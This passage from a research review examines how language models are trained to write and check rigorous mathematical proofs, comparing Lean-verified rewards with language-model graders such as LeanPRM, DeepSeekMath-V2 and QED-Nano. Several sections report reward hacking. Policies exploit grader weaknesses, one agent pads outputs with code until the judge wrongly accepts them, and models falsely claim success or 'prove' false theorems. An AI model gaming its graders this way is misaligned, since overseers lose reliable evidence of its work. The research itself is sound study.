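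Ananthula and Kumarappan partly built this failure into the experiment by training the model's prose on explanations that did not match the programs. It is more informative that multiplying the weight of the added loss by 10,000 did not improve the prose. That loss acts on the activations, not on word choice. The models in these two settings were also tiny by current standards and were trained without reinforcement learning.

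The experiment is a reason for caution about designs in which the check skips the prose, such as Proof-R1, which gives its free reasoning a weight of zero. It isn't evidence that Lean-verified rewards fail, because those rewards do affect the choice of words. Ananthula and Kumarappan propose reinforcement learning as the remedy, with a program scoring the claim that the model writes. As with a prover's informal plan, the explanation would then be rewarded whenever the claim next to it is right.

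### What leading laboratories disclose

General-purpose models now write excellent natural-language proofs, but their developers reveal little about how they trained them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's commentary on figures from Anthropic, lists 2026 USAMO scores of 99.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 96.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0% on the same contest in MathArena's evaluation. The marking may have differed, but that alone could hardly explain such a large improvement. If Lean-verified rewards contributed to it, this would be the best evidence so far that they help.

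The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers the sources of the data and the goal of making the model a well-behaved assistant, but does not mention Lean. The capabilities chapter includes a mathematics benchmark, ArXivMath, but has no heading about proof quality. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes, but does not say what determines the reward. Both training sections are compatible with heavy use of Lean or with none.

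### Students who learn with a proof assistant

Studies of human students are more encouraging, but they offer only an analogy and their samples are small. Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux (2025), in *Proof Assistants for Teaching*, describe a study by Thoma and Iannone in which students who had used Lean seemed to write better proofs on paper, with more accurate notation and a clearer division into goals and subgoals. Another study in their survey, on the proof assistant Coq, reported clear progress but also that teachers greatly underestimate how hard it is to carry the skill over to textbook proofs. Wemmenhove and colleagues (2026), in *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course*, found that students who actively used Waterproof wrote more explicit paper proofs and more often announced which case they were treating. Some carried the program's phrases over into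 Dutch. Active users may have been more diligent to begin with, which would explain part of the difference. Students in such courses also practice writing proofs on paper, whereas a prover rewarded only through Lean gets no feedback on its prose.

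## Lean labels used to train checkers of natural-language proofs

Lean can also help train a separate model that reads prose and could supply the feedback that provers lack. The most developed attempt is LeanPRM, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published in October 2026. (A PRM, or process reward model, scores each step of an argument.)

### How LeanPRM labels a proof

The researchers started from about 17,800 theorems that already had Lean statements, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. For each theorem, a Claude model wrote a single proof attempt, pairing sentences with lines of Lean. The prompt required the sentences to form a complete proof by themselves and barred the model from using powerful tactics to settle the main argument in one step. Because one model wrote both versions together, there was no autoformalizer that could repair a finished proof. The researchers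 hid Lean's response from the model because it would otherwise have fixed its mistakes or given up, and the checker needs real mistakes to learn from.

In one six-step attempt, step 5 contains the unjustified claim that conjugating an element x by y leaves x unchanged. Lean rejects the matching line, so steps 1 to 4 get the label "correct" and steps 5 and 6 "incorrect".

The language model that screens out purely formal failures can try once to fix coding errors, such as a misplaced parenthesis, without changing the argument. It also records the type of each remaining error. If a proof compiled, the model checks that the sentences state the same mathematics as the code.

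After filtering, the collection has 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 labeled steps, and no person labeled any of them.

One source of problems supplies 93% of the incorrect proofs and another supplies 75% of the correct ones, so a checker could guess the verdict from the type of problem. To counter this, the researchers repeated proofs with the rarer verdict until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common within each source.

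Clues in the wording are harder to remove. A filter removed incorrect proofs whose failing step used words such as "unjustified" or "invalid", but it missed at least one admission of failure. In that attempt, Claude has to find arbitrarily large numbers with a certain property, proposes n = 1, and describes the failing step as the weak point of the construction. A checker can learn to spot such admissions, but that won't help it catch a faulty proof that sounds confident.

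### The checker's reward

The checker reads a theorem and its numbered sentences, reasons about them, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it with GRPO and this reward:

r = 0.7 × S + 0.3 × V

V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if not. For a proof with an error, S is the share of correct steps that the checker labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof without errors, S is 1 if the checker accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

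Suppose the checker reads the six-step attempt above and flags only step 6. It accepts all four correct steps but catches one of the two incorrect ones, so S = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. It correctly judges the proof to be flawed, so V = 1 and r = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. It would earn 0 for accepting every step and 0.3 for rejecting every step.

### Lean labels compared with human labels

The main experiment trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 500 updates each. One copy learned to check proofs from the Lean labels. Another learned from PRM800K, a large set of solutions whose steps people had labeled. The third learned to solve problems with a final-answer reward. All scores are percentages:

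| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Solving, final-answer reward | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| Checking, human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Checking, Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench is the researchers' own set of 200 held-out proofs, scored by the share on which the checker labels every step correctly. On Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, the score is the average of the checker's accuracy on sound proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a checker that always gave the same verdict would get 50%. The untrained model probably scored below 50% on Hard2Verify because answers in the wrong format count as wrong. Part of the gain over the untrained model may therefore come from learning the format, which makes the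 comparison between the two trained checkers fairer.

Training on Lean labels gave better results on four of the five benchmarks, with leads of 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench. People marked the proofs in those two, so they provide the best evidence that a model can learn to check natural-language proofs from Lean labels.

Training the solver raised its final-answer accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but did not make it better at judging proofs. It judged them slightly worse than the untrained model did on all four outside benchmarks.

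ProcessBench is the exception. Training on human labels scored 8 points higher there than training on Lean labels, which hardly changed the score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect the main reason is that their labels are stricter. In a separate, longer training run, the number of steps that the checker flagged before the benchmark's official first error rose from 158 to 379. Nobody has examined whether these steps are true but unjustified, in which case a checker of rigor should flag them, or sound, in which case the checker now flags too much.

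A bigger uncertainty is how much of the improvement comes from Lean. LeanPRM consists of proofs, whereas PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with short answers, much like those in ProcessBench. Familiarity with the style of the test could therefore explain much of the pattern in the table. A good control, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't run, would be to train a checker on the LeanPRM proofs with labels from a language model instead of Lean. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains a checker on a large, human-audited set of proofs without Lean labels, but its proofs are different, so a comparison with it would not isolate Lean's contribution either.

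The missing control matters because labels from Claude alone might have worked as well as Lean's, or better. Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote most of the training proofs, scored 83.1% on Hard2Verify and 80.7% on IMO-GradingBench, well above the checker trained on Lean's verdicts. The checker beat Claude only on LeanPRM-Bench, whose labels follow the same conventions as the training data.

The benefit also depended on the model. Training an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on the Lean labels raised its Hard2Verify score from 52.4% to 66.7%, but its ProcessBench and PRMBench scores changed by at most half a point.

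### When Lean's labels punish sound prose

One of Claude's attempts proves that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n. Step 3 uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The matching Lean line cites this fact in a form that doesn't work in the installed version of Mathlib, so Lean stops there and steps 3 to 5 all count as incorrect, although the mathematics is sound. If this proof were in the training data, a checker would get the full reward for rejecting those three steps and 0 for accepting every step.

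The researchers kept this proof out because the language model had attributed the failure to the formalization. The audit of 180 flagged steps mentioned earlier, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, shows how well it made such distinctions in six classes of error:

| Recorded reason for the failure | Type | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | Formal | 28 of 30 |
| Theorem misapplied | Formal | 26 of 30 |
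| Other | Formal | 26 of 30 |
| Automation misused | Formal | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 of 30 |

Between 77% and 93% of the steps in each formal class were sound, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sensibly removed all the proofs in these classes, which made up about a third of the incorrect proofs. But they kept the two mathematical classes in the training data, and 43% of the sampled steps in those were apparently sound too. They attribute most of these to Lean code that failed for formal reasons.

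The true share may be lower than 43%, because Opus 5 can miss gaps. One proof in LeanPRM-Bench, about a set of 1,985 numbers, states the result of an induction without carrying it out. Lean rejected that step, but Opus 5 accepted it and flagged only the next one.

Human judgments of a different system, LeanSide, suggest that such mistakes are hard to avoid. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LeanSide rejected 4% of students' correct steps, or 40 steps. It also rejected about 94 incorrect steps, so roughly 30% of its rejections were mistaken. This share is much higher than 4% because students wrote nearly nine times as many correct steps as incorrect ones.

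The label "correct" is much more reliable than the label "incorrect". In an audit of LeanPRM proofs before the formal failures were removed, Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct, but it found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. These labeling mistakes mostly make the checker too strict, which harms a training reward less than making it too lenient, as the calculations with a and b showed.

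Strictness could still distort a policy's writing, because the wrongly rejected steps tend to be ones that are awkward to express in Lean. A policy rewarded by such a checker might avoid arguments that are easy to explain but hard to formalize, or start to write like a Lean user. The proof about 1,985 numbers begins with a remark about classical reasoning and the decidability of equality, which matters in Lean but is of no use to most readers of an olympiad proof. Some of Guo and colleagues' students similarly added detail to help the software verify steps they already believed were correct.

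The checker still improved when some of its training labels were wrong. The longer run mentioned above included 750 updates on data that still contained the formal failures, followed by 300 on the cleaned set. It reached 79.0% on Hard2Verify and 71.8% on IMO-GradingBench, better than the main run, but it also had about three times as many updates, so the result doesn't show how much the wrong labels lowered its scores.

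### Choosing among several proofs

A checker that can pick a good proof from several attempts can be useful without further training of the policy. IMO-GradingBench has about 33 human-marked proofs for each of its 30 problems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeatedly drew 16 proofs of the same problem and chose one at random from those the checker accepted. The chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time with the Lean-trained checker, compared with 32.4% for a purely random choice. The figure was 33.2% with the checker trained on human labels, which accepted about 79% of all the proofs although only 30% were correct.

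An improvement of 3.5 points is small, and almost two-thirds of the chosen proofs were still wrong. This result may be a better measure of the checker's value as a reward than its 66.4% accuracy on the whole benchmark. A checker can score well on the benchmark partly by recognizing hard problems and rejecting every proof of them, but that doesn't help GRPO, which compares proofs of the same problem.

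### Learning to check prose from formal text

LeanPRM's checker learned from sentences. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a method called FoVer to train checkers on formal solutions, then tested how well they judged ordinary prose.

The training set has 40,000 steps written by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Z3 checked the half that comes from logic problems in symbolic notation. Isabelle checked the other half, which comes from formal proofs that the answers to grade-school word problems are correct. In both halves, 50% of the steps are wrong. The checker learns to output "correct" or "incorrect" for each step.

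Kamoi and colleagues tested the checkers on the prose solutions in ProcessBench, measuring how often they score a correct step above an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Training raised the rate from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen, with gains at every level of difficulty from grade-school to olympiad problems. Part of the gain probably comes from practice at labeling steps, which the untrained models lacked, but the checkers also applied to prose what they had learned from formal text.

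The practical benefit was smaller. When the checkers chose among seven solutions to a mathematics problem, the share of chosen solutions with the right final answer rose from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the average score across five reasoning tasks rose from 86.5% to 87.2%, but the score on grade-school mathematics fell.

FoVer also made the checkers stricter. One problem asks for an integer x between 4.2 and 245/45 (5.444…), and the written solution rounds the upper limit to 5.44. The rounding can't affect the answer, but the score Llama gave this step dropped from 1.00 to 0.68 after training.

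Kamoi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the fact that a checker answers "correct" or "incorrect" whether it reads symbols or sentences, whereas a model that learns to write formal solutions has to change how it writes. Kamoi and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Morishita and colleagues, who trained models directly on formal logic and got little transfer until they turned the solutions into natural language and adjusted the training method. If this explanation is right, success with checkers is poor evidence that training a model to write Lean will improve its natural-language proofs.

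### From better checking to better writing

LeanPRM and FoVer show that formal labels can improve checking, but neither trained a model to write proofs, so they don't show that the labels make proofs more rigorous. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their checkers as reward models in future work. This would avoid formalizing every proof during training, because a 4-billion-parameter model can check the prose directly.

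The closest published experiment does not use Lean. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a language model judge every step of a solution 16 times and took the majority verdict as the label. It trained checkers on these labels, then used the checkers to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B during training. Qwen's average final-answer accuracy on six benchmarks was 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward depended on the known answers. This result is encouraging for learned checkers, but the benchmarks don't measure whether the solutions became more rigorous.

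Better checking did not always produce a better reward. A checker that only labeled the steps scored 67.5% on ProcessBench, and one that also explained each label scored 65.7%. But when the checkers were used as rewards, the policy reached 47.4% with the checker that gave explanations and 44.1% with the one that only gave labels. Rahman and colleagues also had to deal with policies that exploited the checkers' weaknesses. LeanPRM's benchmark scores may therefore not reliably predict how well its checker would work as a reward.

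For formal proofs, a model trained on Lean's verdicts can already provide part of the reward. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas et al., 2026) used such a model to predict the verdicts that Lean had not returned after about 90 seconds. The resulting prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F with one attempt per theorem, compared with 62.4% when every reward came from Lean. The predictor's published accuracy implies that it accepted about 19% of invalid proofs in a benchmark test. But Lean still supplied some of the rewards in each batch, a protection that a checker of natural-language proofs would not have.

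Learning to check might also improve a model's own writing, without a separate reward model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own solutions had the right final answer. The 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for a copy trained to solve problems, and used about a quarter as many tokens. The shorter solutions could be more direct, or they could omit justifications that a proof would need. Final-answer scores can't distinguish the two.

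As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used a Lean-trained checker to reward prose proofs, or to have run the comparison with labels from a language model. An easier first test would be to have LeanPRM's checker and the untrained Qwen3-4B write proofs of the same theorems, and ask people to grade them without knowing which model wrote each one.

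## Proof training rewarded by language-model graders, without Lean

A language model can also grade prose proofs directly, and its grades can serve as the training reward without Lean. Training this way is a natural control for Lean-based training, because a gain in rigor that a grader could produce equally well can't be attributed to Lean specifically.

One clear benefit of graders is that a developer can tell them to penalize missing reasons. Suppose GRPO compares eight proofs of a theorem, four that justify every step and four that say "clearly" where an argument should be. If an autoformalizer filled in the gaps, Lean could accept all eight proofs, and every advantage would then be zero. A grader that gives 1 to the complete proofs and 0.5 to the others would produce advantages of +1 and −1.

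### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade

The best-documented large example is DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model that Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek released in November 2025. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. A complete proof with every step justified gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or severe omission gets 0. A proof that cites a result from a paper must also prove that result.

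This scale penalizes hand-waving explicitly, but it gives the same 0.5 for a small error and a small omission.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a grader to predict the experts' scores. The grader lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts', so giving 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns a reward of 0.5. The loophole is that a grader can earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the faults it lists don't exist.

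To discourage the grader from inventing reasons for its scores, the researchers also had experts rate its written analyses and trained a second model to predict those ratings. They multiplied the grader's reward by the predicted rating, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a correct score with an invented reason earns little or nothing. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement may be partly circular, because the second model that produced these ratings was also used to train the grader.

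The second model also replaced much of the human labeling. For each new proof, the grader writes many analyses, and the second model checks whether the flaws they identify are real. The proof gets the lowest score given by enough confirmed analyses, or 1 if no flaw is confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but don't give a rate of agreement.

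### A reward for admitting mistakes

The model that writes the proofs at first earned only the grader's score. When asked to assess its own work, it tended to declare its proofs correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore required a self-assessment after each proof, on the same three-level scale, and changed the reward to

R = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |C − P|) × M

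P is the grader's score for the proof, C is the score the model claims, and M measures how accurate the self-assessment is. An output in the wrong format gets 0.

Suppose one step of a proof lacks a reason, so P = 0.5. If the model claims a perfect score, its reward is at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. If it points out the gap, the reward can reach 0.62, and if it fills the gap and correctly claims a perfect score, the reward can reach 1. For a worthless proof, the model gets nothing if it falsely claims success and up to 0.24 if it admits the proof fails. Honest self-assessment therefore always raises the reward, but a rigorous proof raises it much more.

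This could reduce the unfounded claims of success that Petrov and colleagues found in nearly every solution to the 2025 USAMO. It also encourages the model to look for gaps before it finishes.

### Who marked DeepSeek's proofs

Two of the published comparisons rely on DeepSeek's own grader. In the first, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition. In the second, its scores on harder olympiad problems rose as it revised its proofs up to seven times. The higher scores in both could partly come from proofs that suit the grader's biases.

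The contest results are stronger evidence because mathematical experts marked the proofs:

| Contest | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human contestant got 90. The problems had been public for about a year, so the model may have seen some of them in training. But official graders later gave a DeepSeek system 86% on the 2025 Putnam, so having seen the problems probably doesn't explain most of the 2024 score.

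These results show that a system can learn to write excellent proofs from rewards that do not use Lean, but not how much the rewards contributed. For each contest problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not have experts mark the starting model's proofs under the same conditions, and mention only that that model tended to write short, error-prone proofs.

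### DeepTheorem's true-or-false reward

*DeepTheorem* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried a reward that needs no grader and takes much less compute. A language model rewrites each theorem into variants that must be true, or must be false, if the original is true. From "6 divides n³ − n for every integer n", it might produce "3 divides n³ − n for every integer n" and "n³ − n is odd for some integer n". The model being trained writes an argument and ends with "proved" or "disproved". It earns 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.

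This reward hardly depends on the argument, since the only checks on it are for gibberish, such as text with almost no spaces. It is in effect a final-answer reward with two possible answers, so guessing earns half the points. A policy that tests a few small numbers and assumes the pattern holds would earn more. If flawed arguments reach the right verdict 90% of the time, the gap between a and b is at most 0.1.

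Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 242,000 such statements and tested them on three sets of competition problems. A model passes a problem only if its verdict is right for every variant, which guessing achieves 11% to 17% of the time. GPT-4o also scored the proofs for logic, completeness, clarity and a correct conclusion. The last column of this table divides the proof score by the share of problems passed:

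| Model (7 billion parameters) | Problems passed | Proof score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 24.6% | 17.8% | 72% |
| Trained to imitate DeepTheorem's proofs | 32.9% | 25.2% | 77% |
| Trained with the true-or-false reward | 47.2% | 34.0% | 72% |

The proof score apparently counts only problems that the model passed, because one model that passed none in a set also scored exactly 0 for its proofs. If so, the ratio is the average quality of the proofs that reached the right verdicts. The reward nearly doubled the proof score compared with the general-purpose model, but the ratio stayed at 72%, so the gain came from more right verdicts. The additional problems were probably harder, which could hide some improvement in the writing. In the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), the reward led to more right verdicts than imitation (35.9% versus 27.8%) but a slightly lower proof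 score (16.1% versus 16.6%).

The reward can miss a false claim, as one sample proof shows. The problem defines P as a polynomial of degree n > 1 with integer coefficients and Q as P applied k times, and asks for a proof or disproof that Q(x) = x has more than n integer solutions. The trained model correctly answers "disproved", but it relies on the false claim that at most n integers lead to repeating values when P is applied over and over. For P(x) = x² − 1, n is 2, but the three integers −1, 0 and 1 all end up alternating between 0 and −1. The model would have earned full reward, and Zhang and colleagues describe the disproof as clear and correct.

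Turning a theorem into a false variant can also remove the part that required a careful proof. In this example, the original olympiad theorem, that Q never has more than n integer fixed points, is hard to prove. Refuting the opposite claim takes only one counterexample, such as P(x) = x² + 1 with k = 1, which has no integer fixed points.

### Rubric rewards in a small open model

A rubric gives the grader a list of criteria for each problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as the weighted sum of the scores on those criteria. A rubric for the divisibility proof could give 1 point for the factorization, 2 for showing that the product is even, 3 for covering all three remainders modulo 3, and 1 for combining the results. The one-line proof with "clearly" would get 1 out of 7, even though every statement in it is true.

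Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) give the most complete open account of such training in *QED-Nano*. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then used GRPO on problems from a set of about 5,000, with 16 attempts per problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point rubric for each problem, listing the main steps, common failures that earn nothing and specific deductions. A smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, graded the attempts. The training used neither Lean nor any other outside tool.

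| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With repeated refinement of each proof | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

Imitation nearly doubled the score on IMO-ProofBench but hardly changed final answers. Much of what the model learned was therefore how to write proofs. Reinforcement learning then raised the ProofBench score by almost 12 points but made no clear difference on IMO-ProofBench. It also raised the final-answer score by 10 points, although it never rewarded answers alone.

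The uneven gain on the two proof benchmarks is a reason for caution. The training rubrics and the grader's instructions follow a method from ProofBench's creators, so the model may have learned what that style of marking rewards. However, an earlier run that skipped imitation raised scores on both benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, which marked all the proofs in the table, is a different model from the training grader, but it also wrote the training rubrics.

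An experienced member of the team read a sample of the proofs. Before proof training, the model's proofs often had obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which the reviewer attributed to its earlier training on final answers. After proof training, its proofs were usually explicit and well structured. This is the most direct evidence here that training without Lean can make natural-language proofs more rigorous, but it comes from one reviewer on the team, who did not count faults by type, and imitation may account for much of the change.

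More rigorous writing did not always come with better answers. When Qu and colleagues had their model repeatedly check and revise its work using DeepSeek's method, its final-answer score fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. They explain that the method rejects correct solutions that skip details, and that the replacements can look more rigorous but be less accurate. However, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 61.5% to 69.8% with the same method.

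In *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reward the main ideas of a proof as well as the proof itself. They extend DeepTheorem's data by labeling the key techniques in each proof, such as a helpful construction or a known theorem, and adding a short sketch. The reward has separate parts for the techniques, the sketch and the finished proof. They report clear gains over ordinary training, but a model that finds the right idea more often will score higher even if it still skips steps.

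The leading laboratories may have used similar rewards on a much larger scale. A version of Google DeepMind's Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO working purely in natural language, so it did not need Lean to write its proofs. But Qu and colleagues describe the training behind such systems as largely undisclosed, so the systems' success does not show which reward works better.

### How language-model graders fail

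A grader's most harmful mistake is to accept a flawed proof. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from recent research. Human experts confirmed only 67% to 83% of the proofs that a language-model judge had accepted. Suppose half of all submitted proofs are sound, the judge accepts 90% of those (a = 0.9), and experts confirm 75% of everything it accepts. Then it must also accept 30% of the flawed proofs (b = 0.3). At these rates, the reward would still favor sound proofs, but the policy would often get credit for flawed ones.

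Errors are especially easy to miss in long calculations. One of QED-Nano's refined proofs, for a geometry problem from the 2025 IMO, got 7 out of 7 from Gemini 3 Pro and 0 from the human reviewer. It uses the letter D first for a point and then for a number, later confuses that number with its square, and contains a wrong formula. It also skips a major computation with the phrase "A straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification shows that". In another proof, the model claims that arctanh is convex between −1 and 1, which is false for negative values. To support the claim, it computes the first derivative and calls it the second. The checking step in the refinement process missed this too.

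The reviewer agreed with Gemini on most problems, and when they differed, Gemini's score was usually slightly too high. Some of these errors came from the rubrics. One rubric gave a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, which the reviewer considered too trivial to deserve credit. A small bonus like this does little harm in GRPO if every attempt gets it, so Qu and colleagues judged graders by how well they ranked attempts at the same problem. Even after each problem's average was subtracted, GPT-OSS-20B's scores differed from human marks by an average of 1.21 points out of 7, which is enough to confuse a complete proof with one that has a minor gap.

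Human marks also vary, which limits how accurate any grader can be. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted faults in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO, including vague notation and unjustified uses of lemmas. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 solutions, and their marks were within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having a model defend each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly compare the defenses, but this takes many more calls to the model than grading once.

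More worryingly, a false problem statement can mislead graders. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an "if and only if" claim about minimum spanning trees (sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the least total weight) that is false in one direction. Some models found a counterexample, and graders took points off because the models had not proved the claim. For a false statement in algebra, language-model graders rewarded invented proofs that human markers gave 0. A model trained on such grades could learn to "prove" whatever it is asked to. MathArena found even strong models doing this with false theorems.

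Graders may also become less reliable as the policy changes. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) raises this concern about new styles of proof writing but does not measure the effect. Outside mathematics, *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during training to fill its outputs with complicated code until the judge wrongly accepted them. Qu and colleagues found no clear sign that QED-Nano was exploiting Gemini 3 Pro. This is somewhat reassuring, because tricks that work only on the training grader would not have raised the scores Gemini gave, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses that the two graders share.

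DeepSeek responded to this drift by repeatedly retraining the grader on the policy's latest proofs. That works well if the grader misses errors at random. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain error, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the grader never recognizes that kind of error, more analyses will not help, and the automatic labeling would mark the flawed proof as perfect and train the next grader to accept it.

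### What Lean would add, and what it would cost

Lean is most reliable at catching the errors these graders are most likely to miss, and its kernel doesn't become easier to exploit as the policy improves. A faithful Lean version of the arctanh proof would fail at the convexity claim. But the software around the kernel still needs care. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an unfinished proof that compiled and passed a search for the word "sorry" because a tactic had introduced the same placeholder indirectly.

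The first disadvantage of using Lean is that it limits which problems can be included. A language-model grader can read a proof in any field, and DeepSeek could use problems directly from a website. According to *Mathesis*, most Lean provers need an expert to write the formal statement first. An autoformalizer can write it instead, but may get the meaning wrong. Some subjects are also harder to include in Lean. Geometry and combinatorics made up 48 of the 91 problems in DeepSeek's own test, whereas the theorems behind LeanPRM are mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory.

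The second drawback of using Lean is that translation can introduce errors. An autoformalizer may fill in a reason or case that the original proof omits. Language-model graders also make many mistakes, but they can detect such omissions because they read the original text.

Computation is the third cost. Each update in QED-Nano's training required scoring 1,024 proofs, which a 20-billion-parameter model could grade quickly. Formally checking the same proofs would cost about $4,100 per update, assuming $4 per proof, which is roughly what it cost to run Leanstral on each Putnam problem.

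Careful grading also takes a lot of compute. In DeepSeek's contest search, each round could produce 512 revised proofs. If each got 64 analyses, 16 rounds would require more than 500,000 analyses for one problem. Developers can do this for a contest, but not for every proof in training. Lean's kernel needs to check a finished formal proof only once. With Lean, most of the compute goes into producing the formal proof, which is why *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes formal proving as carrying a heavy performance penalty compared with natural language.

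### Comparing and combining the two rewards

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between copies of the same model, some trained to write natural-language proofs with a Lean-verified reward and others with a language-model grader. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalent comparison for proof checkers is also missing.

DeepTheorem's evaluation offers a rough substitute, because Zhang and colleagues asked two Lean-trained provers for natural-language proofs. With GPT-4o as the grader, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had an average proof score of 17.4%, compared with 14.2% for the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and 17.8% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct, which is about the same size. These results count against the idea that training in Lean automatically makes a model much better at proofs in prose. However, the provers started from different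 base models and had specialized in writing code, and the score depends heavily on the verdict.

The sketch model in Seed-Prover 1.5 is rewarded only if Lean accepts its sketch and a language model approves it, which is the closest published combination of the two checks. The model is trained to write Lean, but the same idea could work for prose. The grader would read the whole proof and take off points for missing reasons and cases, while Lean would check only the claims that are easy to state formally, such as an identity or the convexity of a function. This would avoid translating the full argument into Lean, and each check would cover faults that the other tends to miss. To find out whether Lean improves the proofs enough to justify the extra work, researchers could compare a model trained with both checks to a copy trained with the grader alone.

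## Published AI proofs that come with Lean code

Without such a comparison, the proofs that leading laboratories publish are the best evidence of how their models' writing relates to Lean. In several large releases in 2026, developers posted papers with Lean code for the same results, so outsiders can check whether each paper agrees with its code and whether papers with code contain fewer errors.

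### How much of OpenAI's release Lean covers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from a model it had not yet released. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs with its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and promised to add more as it obtained them.

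Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, discusses this code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. He says around 45% of the papers have some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. The most likely reason for the difference is that the release has nearly two papers per problem, so two papers can share a theorem. Leech and colleagues give a figure of 42% for complete Lean certificates, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third for results with formal proofs.

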